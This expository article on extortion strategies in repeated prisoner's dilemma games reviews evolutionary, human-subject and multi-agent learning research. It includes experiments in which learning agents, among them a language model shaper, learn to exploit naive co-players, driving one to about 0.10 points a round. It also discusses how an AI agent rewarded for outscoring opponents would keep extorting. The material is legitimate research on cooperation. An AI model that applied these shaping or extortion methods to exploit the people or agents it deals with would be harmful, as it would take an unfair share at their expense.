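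PSO Gambler works differently. After the extortioner breaks mutual cooperation by exploiting it, PSO Gambler cooperates again with probability 0.5217. Mutual cooperation returns only if the extortioner also cooperates in that round, which it does with probability φ(χ + 4). The extortioner breaks mutual cooperation with probability 2φ(χ − 1). Because φ appears in both probabilities, it cancels out, leaving

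0.5217 × (χ + 4) / [2(χ − 1)]

rounds of mutual cooperation for each round in which the extortioner exploits its opponent. At χ = 1.1 this is about 13 rounds, but at χ = 3 it is less than one. A greedier extortioner therefore loses most of the mutual cooperation that it would otherwise profit from.

The next table shows the extortioner's long-run average payoff against four fixed opponents. In the first row, the extortion factor is 1, so the extortioner plays tit-for-tat, and both players start by cooperating.

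| Extortion factor (χ) | Always-cooperate | Generous strategy | PSO Gambler | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.1 | 3.08 | 2.83 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 2.56 |

Against the generous strategy and PSO Gambler, an extortioner can always raise its score by demanding slightly less, until it reaches an equal split.

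Chen and Fu also tested learners that could use strategies other than extortion but reacted only to the other player's last move. In the game they played, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 4. Against class D strategies, the learners always learned to reward cooperation with cooperation. Against some class A strategies, they could end up defecting permanently, depending on where they started. An unbending strategy therefore removes the reward for greater extortion, but it does not guarantee that every learner will learn to cooperate.

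### Win-stay, lose-shift punishes without correcting

Win-stay, lose-shift also prevents an extortioner from earning 3 points a round, but with the standard payoffs it isn't unbending.

Once the factor-3 extortioner breaks mutual cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift, play settles into a cycle. After mutual defection, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates and the extortioner defects and earns 5. Win-stay, lose-shift then defects until mutual defection returns. In the meantime, the extortioner sometimes cooperates and earns 0. This happens for an average of 7/13 of a round per cycle, as it does against any opponent that cooperates only after mutual defection.

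Each cycle therefore contains, on average, one round in which the extortioner earns 5, one in which both earn 1, and 7/13 of a round in which win-stay, lose-shift earns 5. The average cycle lasts 33/13 rounds. The extortioner earns 6 points per cycle, or 2.36 per round, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 1.45 per round. Both earn less than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation would give them.

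But a higher extortion factor χ reduces the extortioner's loss, because the extortioner then cooperates less often while its opponent is defecting. Its average payoff rises towards 2.67 as χ grows. An extortioner that starts at χ = 2 and adjusts it in small steps will therefore keep raising χ, even though an exactly equal split would earn it more than any unequal one.

### When the extortioner can finish behind

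The extortioner's guarantee against falling behind fails when T + S is less than 2P. In that case, players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than they would by always defecting, and the extortioner loses more than its opponent.

For example, Chen and Fu use payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. A factor-3 extortioner playing against win-stay, lose-shift averages −0.52, while its opponent averages −0.17. At a factor of 2, the averages are −0.45 and −0.23, so a greedier extortioner loses more while its opponent loses less. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending in this kind of game.

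The target takes a loss when it outscores the extortioner. It could avoid any loss by always defecting, and it would average 0.38 against the factor-3 extortioner by always cooperating. The extortioner is therefore vulnerable to an opponent willing to lose a little, but an opponent that cares only about its own score has no reason to resist.

### How population size changes the result

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether a strategy spreads when higher-scoring players reproduce more or others copy them. These models can also apply to programs if users switch to whichever program earns the most.

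Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, concentrated on the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up some payoff so that the other player gains a larger amount. They compared extortion with tit-for-tat, always-defect, always-cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift, and found that extortion was not part of any Nash equilibrium among these strategies. They also found that win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner when the population has more than 1 + χ players.

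The hardest case is a single win-stay, lose-shift player in a population of M players who are otherwise all extortioners. If it gains s points above P from each match, it gains (M − 1)s in total. Each extortioner gains χs from its one match with this player and nothing from its matches with other extortioners. The win-stay, lose-shift player is therefore ahead if M − 1 is greater than χ. When χ is 3, this requires at least five players. Each extortioner still wins its match against this player, but in a large population that win is a small part of the extortioner's total.

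*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds the same threshold for small changes in strategy, so extortioners must demand more as the population grows. In a population of 100, an extortioner needs an extortion factor above 99 to resist a slightly more generous newcomer. At that factor, a player who always cooperates with the extortioner earns only about 0.03 points a round more than P.

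When Hilbe and colleagues let simulated players adopt any memory-one strategy, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, which with their settings meant ten players or fewer. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift became common in larger populations, and average payoffs rose.

Hilbe and colleagues report that Adami and Hintze independently found that extortion does not prevail in large populations. Adami and Hintze tested several ZD strategies with the standard payoffs, using equations for a changing population and simulations of individual players. They also considered players who carry a recognisable tag and extort only those without it. Such players avoid the losses that extortioners inflict on each other, but they need a reliable way to recognise one another.

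Generous strategies, by contrast, never outscore an opponent, but two generous players earn 3 points each. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, a generous strategy outperformed every other entrant in Stewart and Plotkin's tournaments, including the extortioner. Stewart and Plotkin also showed that many generous strategies are evolutionarily robust, meaning that selection does not favour any new strategy over a population that already uses them.

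In a simulation by Chen and Fu with 100 players and rare changes of strategy, generous ZD players, tit-for-tat and PSO Gambler were all more common than average. Extortioners almost disappeared when payoffs strongly influenced which strategies spread. In a population of only two, however, a factor-2 extortioner beats PSO Gambler, because PSO Gambler has no other opponents against whom it could make up the difference.

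Extortioners can still help a population become cooperative. A lone cooperator does badly among players who always defect, because they never return its cooperation. An extortioner does as well as the defectors, so extortion can spread among them by chance. Players who cooperate more can then gain, because extortioners partly reward cooperation. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* reports simulations in which excluding extortionate strategies lowered average payoffs at every population size. In large populations, cooperation almost never emerged without extortioners.

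The resulting cooperation may not last. In the same model, unconditional cooperators can gradually replace generous players because the two earn the same when they meet, and selfish players can then easily exploit the population.

The result also changes when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at about the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually adopted extortion and received more than 90% of the surplus because the symbionts adjusted to them. Extortion lasts in this setting only if the hosts change slowly, since a host could earn even more by always defecting once the symbionts cooperate fully.

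### A test with larger populations and more varied strategies

Many earlier evolutionary studies used small populations or assumed that new strategies are rare. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, varied both population size and how often new strategies appear, simulating populations of up to 100,000 players.

In each generation, every player chooses a random partner for a repeated game. Each player then either adopts a random new strategy or compares its score with another player's and may copy that player. New strategies often have probabilities close to 0 or 1, where many of the most effective strategies lie.

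With 100 players and a 1-in-10,000 chance of adopting a random strategy, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players and a 1-in-100 chance, memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round, reached the maximum average payoff in all of them. In one donation game, where cooperating cost about 95% of the benefit it provided, players who remembered two rounds cooperated 54% of the time in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000.

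Nowak attributes the difference to how cooperation breaks down. Reciprocating players gradually become too lenient, which gives defectors a chance to spread. In a large population, a steady supply of new strategies keeps the reciprocators diverse and slows this drift, but in a small population it disrupts cooperation.

He also tested whether the result depended on noise, memory and an endless game:

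- **Noise:** In the main simulations, every player had at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of making either move. When this minimum rose to about 1 in 100, average payoffs fell in some games.
- **Memory:** Remembering one round was enough for the prisoner's dilemma. Players needed two rounds to reach the maximum reliably in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to either move is the opposite move.
- **Random endings:** The results for memory-one strategies were essentially unchanged when each round had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the last.

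The noise and random-ending tests cover favourable conditions, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending after each round still gives an average of 1,000 rounds. Nowak does not report separately on extortioners, but his result limits how common they can be. Two extortioners earn only P from each other, so a population close to the maximum average payoff cannot contain many of them.

### People who punish extortion

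Human players often resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports this result from an experiment that Wang and colleagues later revisited. The extortionate program outscored every human it played but earned less than the generous program. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioner, which reduced its earnings more than their own.

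Those programs could not respond to punishment by becoming fairer. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) instead paired 102 biology students with one another for 49 rounds. The students did not know how many rounds they would play. In each round they received €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing, which is the standard payoffs at ten cents per point.

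One condition had no prize. In another, one randomly chosen student in each pair could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other. In the third, either student could win the €10 this way. The prize was large, since two students who cooperated in every round would each have earned only €14.70 from the rounds.

| Prize for outscoring the partner | Cooperation | Average earnings per round | Rounds of mutual defection |
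|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | €0.231 | 24% |
| One chosen student could win it | 35% | €0.189 | 46% |
| Either student could win it | 35% | €0.190 | 45% |

Becks and Milinski found students whose play resembled extortion when the prize was offered, and nine whose play resembled a generous strategy when it was not. The extortioners' partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. Most extortioners became less cooperative when only one student could win the prize.

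Not counting the prize, the extortionate players earned less than the generous players in the condition without a prize, but the prize more than made up the difference. An AI agent whose developer rewards it for beating its opponents would have the same reason to keep extorting, because an opponent that refuses to give in lowers the extortioner's score but does not outscore it.

Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour did not meet the strict definition of extortion. They also limited possible extortioners to students who had earned at least 10% more than their partners, so the experiment does not show how often attempts at extortion fail.

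In a questionnaire, partners rated how much they would like to play with the same person again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average of 2.0. Extortioners received 5.1 when only one student could win the prize and 3.5 when both could. Extortion may therefore lose a player future partners as well as points, although the students in this experiment could not choose whom to play.

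Whether people can extort one another also depends on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that participants tried to get a larger share than their opponents, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

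### An agent that learns to enforce equal payoffs

A player can protect itself from being outscored without knowing the payoff formula in advance. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) built a learning agent, an "enforcer", that discovers how to keep the two players' payoffs equal. Their method also works in stochastic games, where the payoffs can change from round to round.

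The enforcer trains one neural network to choose moves and another to keep a kind of account of what each player owes. The training reduces the difference between the current round's imbalance in payoffs and the imbalance the enforcer's next move is expected to correct. It does not try to maximise the enforcer's own score.

Tit-for-tat shows how such an account works in a long game. Give the enforcer's defection a value of 5 and its cooperation a value of 0. In every round, the enforcer's payoff minus the other player's equals the value of the enforcer's current move minus the value of its next one. For example, if the enforcer exploits a cooperator, it earns 5 points more than the other player in that round, then cooperates in the next, so the value of its move falls from 5 to 0. If both players cooperate or both defect, the value doesn't change and neither player gets ahead. These differences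 form a telescoping sum, so the two players' average payoffs converge over a long game.

McAvoy and colleagues trained the enforcer in the standard prisoner's dilemma against 100 random memory-one opponents, one after another, in games that lasted 100 rounds on average. The enforcer started with a random strategy that opponents could exploit. After training, almost every possible pair of scores lay close to a line running from 1 point each to 3 points each, so an opponent could raise its own score only by raising the enforcer's by about the same amount. The enforcer had learned to behave much like tit-for-tat, although its training objective was only to equalize payoffs.

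They also paired the enforcer with an agent that learned to maximise its own payoff. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma came between many rounds in which neither agent could earn anything, so the enforcer had to carry rewards and punishments across the gaps. Average payoffs rose for both agents over 100 runs. But in some runs the selfish agent failed to find the best outcome, even though the enforcer had made cooperation the way to reach it.

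To get this protection, the enforcer must give up trying to raise its own share. McAvoy and colleagues describe it as "removing itself from the game", because the other player alone determines how much both of them earn. The enforcer must also keep its strategy after training. Against a fixed extortioner, the enforcer's line and the extortioner's line cross only at P, so both would earn 1 point a round. The enforcer is not outscored, but it forgoes the 0.91 points a round it could have gained by giving in.

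### What refusing costs

Against a fixed factor-3 extortioner, every form of resistance lowers the target's score. Full cooperation earns the target 1.91 points a round, compared with 1.40 for the generous strategy in the earlier example, 1.30 for PSO Gambler and 1.00 for tit-for-tat. A target that resists can recover the difference only if the extortioner changes its strategy.

Resisting can benefit the target if the extortioner adapts. The generous target loses 0.51 points a round while it resists and gains 1.09 points a round if the extortioner then offers an equal split. It has a net gain once the equal split has lasted about half as long as the resistance. A target that refuses to cooperate at all needs the equal split to last five sixths as long as the resistance.

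If both sides are learning, the target may give in first. Chen and Fu modelled this by varying how quickly an extortioner and an unbending target changed their strategies. They found that a target that learned quickly could still enforce fairness, as long as it remained partly unbending. But in the model for class A, two of the target's four probabilities stayed fixed, so it could never become a fully naive learner. Chen and Fu also acknowledge that people may give up resisting too soon.

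They add that extortion can be hard to detect from a limited number of rounds. This is less of a problem for a player that uses an unbending strategy against everyone, because generous players and PSO Gambler still earn 3 points a round with others like themselves. It matters more for a player that wants to give in to fixed extortioners and resist only those that might change.

Refusal also works poorly when the extortioner can find someone else to play. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested a condition in which one player could replace a partner. Of the 29 players in that position, 13 behaved as extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while players who did not extort and their partners both averaged 22.1 cents.

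An AI agent with a fixed policy cannot respond to resistance during a game, but its developer may replace or retrain it if it earns too little. The target that resisted would then have accepted a lower score to bring about a change that mostly benefits the agent's later opponents. A target that cares only about its own score does better by giving in, unless it expects to meet the new version.

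## The case that mutual extortion teaches agents to cooperate

When both players are learning, an extortioner's opponent keeps changing its strategy, which affects what the extortioner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that this mutual influence can turn extortion into cooperation. On their account, agents first learn to extort naive learners. When two such agents then train against each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. Without this pressure, learning agents usually learn from each other to defect.

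### Why naive learners usually defect

Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. With these values, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Suppose a naive learner plays a long game against someone who cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and probability b after it defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 point immediately and gains an average of 2(a − b) points in the next round. Cooperating therefore raises the learner's total score only if a − b is greater than 1/2. If a and b start as random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of this is one in eight.

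Most naive learners therefore start by learning to defect. A learner that defects whatever the other player does gives that player no reason to cooperate either. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. They also stop learning how to respond to cooperation, because neither ever encounters it.

Some naive learners do cooperate, however. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with Q-learning agents, which economists often use to model pricing software. A Q-learner keeps a table with the estimated long-run value of each move after each outcome of the last round. It usually chooses the move with the higher value, but sometimes tries a random one. After every round it updates one entry:

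new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + w × best value available next).

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiments, and w is the continuation probability. The table does not represent the other player's learning, so a Q-learner is a naive learner.

The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set 28%, 60% or 92% of the way from P to T, compared with halfway in the standard game. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each condition until their strategies settled, then measured how often they cooperated over the next 1,000 rounds. The human results came partly from their own experiments with 240 participants and partly from earlier studies.

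| Continuation probability (w) | R = 32: Q-learners / people | R = 40: Q-learners / people | R = 48: Q-learners / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve conditions, and significantly more in eight. But Q-learners cooperated in more than half of the rounds when games were long and the rewards for cooperating were high.

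They often did so by cooperating only after mutual defection, a strategy that people did not use. Two players with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues explain how it can arise by chance. While both agents defect, each one's estimated value for defecting may fall until cooperating looks better. If both switch at about the same time, both earn R, which reinforces the change. The strategy is easy to exploit, because an opponent that always defects earns T every second round.

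This kind of cooperation also depends on how the agents are trained. When they tried many more random moves, cooperation rose to about 85% and 91% in the two most favourable conditions, slightly above the human rates, but fell from 38% to about 8% with w = 0.95 and R = 32. When ten Q-learners changed partners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless w was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Naive learners can therefore learn to cooperate without extortion, but not reliably.

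### From LOLA to M-FOS

Opponent shaping means acting to steer what the other agent learns. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues published an influential method for it, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let V(x, y) be an agent's average payoff when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. A naive learner adjusts x to raise V(x, y) and takes y as given. A LOLA agent adjusts x to raise V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the change it expects the opponent to make next to raise the opponent's own payoff. That change depends on x. For example, if the agent rewards cooperation, the opponent will next move towards cooperating more, and the LOLA agent counts this as a benefit of its own strategy.

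According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), LOLA's main success was that two agents using it could learn tit-for-tat by playing each other. Its limits were that each agent needed to know the other's learning rule, the calculations were noisy, and the method accounted for only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

Lu and colleagues addressed these problems in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. An inner agent plays the rounds, while an outer agent sets the inner agent's strategy and learns from the total payoff over many episodes. Because the opponent updates its strategy between episodes, the outer agent can learn by trial and error which behaviour teaches the opponent to play in ways that raise that payoff. M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated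 prisoner's dilemma.

### Credit for what the other player learns

Meulemans and colleagues replaced the two-part agent with a single neural network that receives the record of many consecutive episodes. In their main prisoner's dilemma experiment, this learning-aware agent played 20 episodes of ten rounds against the same opponent. A naive opponent received only the current episode and updated its weights after each one, while the learning-aware agent received everything since the first episode and updated its weights only after the twentieth.

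For this to work, training must give the agent credit for changes in its opponent's behaviour. The difficulty is that the naive learner plays 16 games side by side and learns from all of them at once. One move by the learning-aware agent affects the payoff in a single game now. Through the opponent's next update, it also has a small effect on all 16 games in every later episode. The method, called COALA-PG, therefore gives each move a credit of

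(remaining payoff in this game and episode) ÷ 16 + (average payoff across all 16 games in later episodes).

M-FOS leaves out the division by 16, so an immediate gain counts 16 times too much compared with a later one. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting always brings an immediate gain. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues had achieved cooperation with M-FOS, but in a simpler setup with memory-one agents and exactly calculated payoffs.

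### How extortion turned into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also studied the mechanism more closely using memory-one agents, whose expected payoffs they calculated exactly. Learning-aware agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started by always defecting.

The learned strategies resembled ZD extortioners. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the ZD formula to the four probabilities of each of 64 learned strategies by adjusting χ and φ. The formula fitted these strategies well but fitted 64 random strategies poorly. The researchers did not expect an exact match, because their agents maximised their total payoff over the opponent's whole course of learning and so benefited from teaching quickly, whereas a ZD extortioner's long-run score does not depend on how long the target takes to give in.

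Two of these extortioners then trained against each other, and both became cooperative. In the final experiment, agents trained from the start against different kinds of opponent.

| Opponents during training | What the learning-aware agents learned |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | To extort naive learners |
| Learning-aware agents only | To defect against each other |
| A mixture of both | To cooperate with each other and extort naive learners |

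The group without naive learners failed because its members never saw each other learn. They all updated only after the full series of episodes, so defecting had no visible effect on how the other agent played later, and each agent was effectively a naive learner.

In the mixed group, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium. The only small change in strategy that helps an agent that always defects is to sometimes cooperate after a round in which it defected and the other agent cooperated. This rewards a naive learner for trying cooperation, so that learner cooperates more in future. The same change gives other learning-aware agents a reason to cooperate. In the experiment, the learning-aware agents quickly learned to shape naive learners and took longer to cooperate fully with each other.

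The neural networks behaved in the same way, although nobody told them which kind of opponent they faced. Agents that had trained only against naive learners defected little in the early episodes, then exploited their opponents' cooperation towards the end.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game with more than two moves. In CleanUp-lite, two players collect apples on a grid of 20 squares. Apples grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted, and cleaning the river takes time away from collecting apples. A player can also freeze the other for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. When learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more equally and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. Naive learners also collected more apples alongside learning-aware agents than alongside the earlier ones.

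### Extortion within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues had to design a naive learner and a slower, learning-aware agent separately. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could play both roles. The agent would be a naive learner because it adapted quickly within a game, while slower changes to its weights would teach it to shape others.

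The games lasted 100 rounds and had the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player whose five cooperation probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents were not told who they were playing, so they had to work this out from the moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is standard and makes a move more likely if it leads to a better payoff than expected. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own and trains a network to predict moves and payoffs. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the move with the better predicted result. PPI training began with 200,000 games between random memory-one players.

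Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages to find out why.

**Learning to adapt.** The researchers first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and move towards the best reply. It could do this in context, without updating its weights.

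**Learning to extort.** Next they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by rewarding some cooperation, which led the frozen agent to cooperate on unequal terms.

The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 points per round, which was more than its opponent but slightly less than the 1 point each player would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25, but its irregular play suggested to Weis and colleagues that it had found a complex way to exploit this particular opponent.

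Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a game, each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more as the rounds went on. Training reinforced this, so the agents also became more cooperative from one game to the next. Both PPI and A2C agents reached cooperation, but some A2C pairs later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

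They also removed parts of the original set-up to see what cooperation depended on. In one version, the agents played only against another learning agent, without the random memory-one players, and learned to defect. For PPI, this version also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of moves, so it removed two sources of experience at once.

In the other version, the random players remained, but each agent learned at the start of the game who it was facing. If the opponent was a memory-one player, the agent received its exact cooperation probabilities. Otherwise it received a marker for another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. Because they no longer had to discover the opponent's strategy during the game, they had much less reason to adapt within it, and another learner can extort an agent only if that agent adapts.

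### Why learning extortioners do not stay at P

Two fixed extortioners average only P because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. If they can learn, both have a reason to start.

Suppose two copies of the factor-3 extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) play the standard game, and one begins to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. It initially loses 1 point each time, but may start a period of partial cooperation. Solving the Markov chain shows that, by the time both defect again, this copy has gained an average of 3.25 points more than continued mutual defection would have given it, even after the initial loss. The other copy has gained an average of 9.75 points more.

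The player that makes the offer still gets the smaller share, but it earns more than it would by waiting. The other player has the same reason to make offers. One offer from each side brings both players a total of 13 points above P. If both learn to make offers equally often, they gain equally.

Neither player is then an extortioner in the strict sense. Their other probabilities of cooperating also tend to rise at first. The proof by Miyagawa and colleagues implies that cooperating more after any outcome never lowers a player's score against a fixed extortioner. This explains why learning initially moves both players toward cooperation, but the proof does not cover the whole path because both soon stop being extortioners.

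By the same reasoning, an agent that learns only how to influence its opponent, and not how to respond to its opponent's current strategy, behaves like a player committed to extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found this in LOLA when they varied how many of the opponent's future learning steps each agent took into account. Two agents learned to cooperate when they looked a few steps ahead, but with 20 steps both earned little, because each planned for an opponent that would have given in by then, and neither gave in.

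They checked this explanation by holding one of the 20-step LOLA agents fixed and training a new naive learner against it. The naive learner gave in to extortion, so the LOLA agent had not simply learned to defect. They then changed the training so that two agents with many look-ahead steps also responded to each other's present behaviour, and the agents' payoffs improved. Extortion therefore leads to cooperation only if each extortioner can also be extorted.

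### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model could shape another's learning. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each model chose a move by producing a single letter, without writing out reasoning. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Their method, ShapeLLM, makes one copy a naive learner and the other a shaper. The naive learner received the game's rules and the last round's moves, and updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The shaper also received a record of how often each outcome had occurred, including in earlier episodes. It updated its weights only after five episodes, so it could learn from how the other model had changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran the experiment five times, each with a different random seed.

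| Pair | First model's average | Second model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The shaper cooperated often at first. It then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

This goes beyond the extortion that Press and Dyson described. With these payoffs, a player can average more than 3.67 only if its opponent averages less than 1. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but it had not learned to do so, possibly because it almost always cooperated by then and had few chances to discover that defecting scored higher. The result shows how badly a naive learner can do while it is still learning, rather than a learner accepting terms that leave it better off than refusing would.

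The shaper did not succeed merely because it had more information. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode, both still averaged 1.00. Changing the naive learner's initial tendency to cooperate had little effect on the shaper's score. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's score to 3.50, while the opponent scored 0.53.

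A shaper can also teach cooperation if its own rewards favour cooperating. In another experiment, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while the naive learner's payoffs stayed the same. Every run reached mutual cooperation, and the naive learner averaged 2.86 points.

These experiments support the first part of the argument, that learning agents can discover how to exploit naive learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not train two shapers against each other, so they did not test whether language models that extort each other would learn to cooperate.

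### What the cooperation depends on

The evidence that mutual extortion leads to cooperation comes mostly from small neural networks. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments had recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, and their fixed opponents had strategies defined by only five numbers. CleanUp-lite is more complicated, but still has just two players and a few possible moves. The two main studies come from the same team at Google and share several authors. LOLA provides some independent support, because its agents learned to cooperate before anyone had proposed this explanation.

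Training must also include opponents other than naive learners, because an agent trained only against naive learners will probably learn to extort. A developer whose agent will mostly meet naive learners in use may have little reason to add other opponents, since extorting naive learners earns the agent a higher payoff. Agents that learn to cooperate with one another in a mixed group also continue to extort naive learners, so weaker agents do not necessarily share in the cooperation.

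Companies may not be able to reproduce the uncertainty about opponents either. A purchasing agent, for example, may know which supplier it is dealing with and have a record of that supplier's past behaviour. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents that knew who they faced learned to defect. But those agents received the complete strategy of every fixed opponent, far more than a company would normally know. The experiments did not cover partial information, such as a name and a few past deals.

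The process also takes a lot of joint training. The A2C agents had still not settled after 70,000 updates. Agents from different companies may meet only after their training is over, and any cooperation they then reached in context would be lost when the interaction ended.

### Meeting an extortioner from outside the training group

An agent that has learned to cooperate in a mixed group might later meet a fixed extortioner that took no part in its training. Weis and colleagues don't report testing their final agents this way. But their frozen agent, which had learned to find the best reply to fixed players, gave in to extortion, which suggests that their final agents might too.

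The final agents still played half of their training games against fixed memory-one players, so training continued to reward them for finding the best reply. Against a fixed extortioner, that reply is full cooperation.

The agent might also misjudge the extortioner. Few of the random players in its training would have rewarded cooperation as consistently as an extortioner does, and only one in ten would have had less than a 10% chance of cooperating after mutual defection. Weis and colleagues found that their agents often defected against fixed players that did not behave like tit-for-tat. If an agent treated an extortioner the same way, both would average about 1 point a round.

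An agent trained against fixed opponents also has no reason to learn an unbending strategy such as PSO Gambler. If it resists a fixed extortioner, it loses points that it never recovers, because the extortioner will not lower its demand.

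## How long the interaction lasts and whether its end is known

An extortioner's target accepts the smaller share because cooperating now makes the extortioner more likely to cooperate later. Extortion therefore works only if enough rounds remain, and it also depends on what the players know about when the interaction will end.

Press and Dyson analysed an endless game, in which every round is followed by another. In a game with a random end, another round follows each time with probability w, so the game eventually stops, but neither player knows while playing a round whether it is the last. In a game with a known end, both players know from the start that they will play exactly N rounds. Ichinose and Masuda call games with a random end "finitely repeated", a phrase that other researchers use for games with a known number of rounds. The difference matters because players can reason backwards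 from the last round only if they know in advance which round it is.

### Extortion when the end is random

When the end is random, a promise to cooperate in the next round is worth less, because the next round may never come. What counts for the target is w × p, the chance that another round follows and the extortioner cooperates in it. Ichinose and Masuda's formulas show that an extortioner can still force an exact relation between the two players' expected scores. It must set these products, instead of the probabilities themselves, equal to the values it would use in an endless game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that means

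w × p1 = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1)
w × p2 = 1 − φ(4χ + 1)
w × p3 = φ(χ + 4)
w × p4 = 0.

In an endless game, the factor-3 extortioner with φ = 1/26 cooperates with probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). At w = 0.9, it must raise the first three to about 0.94, 0.56 and 0.30, while the fourth stays at 0.

An exact extortioner must also open with defection. Suppose it opened with cooperation against a player who always defects. It would earn 0 in the first round while the other player earned 5, and it could never win those points back. Its average would be below 1 and the other player's above 1, but the extortion relation requires that either both players average above 1 or neither does. In an endless game this problem disappears, because one round has no weight in the long-run average.

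Generous strategies, by contrast, must open with cooperation and always cooperate after mutual cooperation. A player who wants to fix the other's average payoff can open with either move, but the choice affects the payoff the player enforces.

No strategy can enforce an exactly equal split when the end is random. A player who opens with cooperation never catches up with an opponent who always defects, and a player who opens with defection takes a lead over an opponent who always cooperates and never closes the gap. Tit-for-tat therefore enforces equality only approximately, though more closely as the game gets longer.

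### Why short games leave only harsh demands

Ichinose and Masuda prove that an exact extortioner exists only if w is greater than

max[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)].

With the standard payoffs, the two terms are 1/2 and 1/3, so w must exceed 1/2. Generous strategies have the same threshold, and so does cooperation sustained by the threat of permanent defection.

The second term comes from the opening defection. A target that always cooperates earns 0 in the first round. Even if the extortioner cooperates in every later round, the target's average is only 3w, so the target gains only if 3w is greater than 1.

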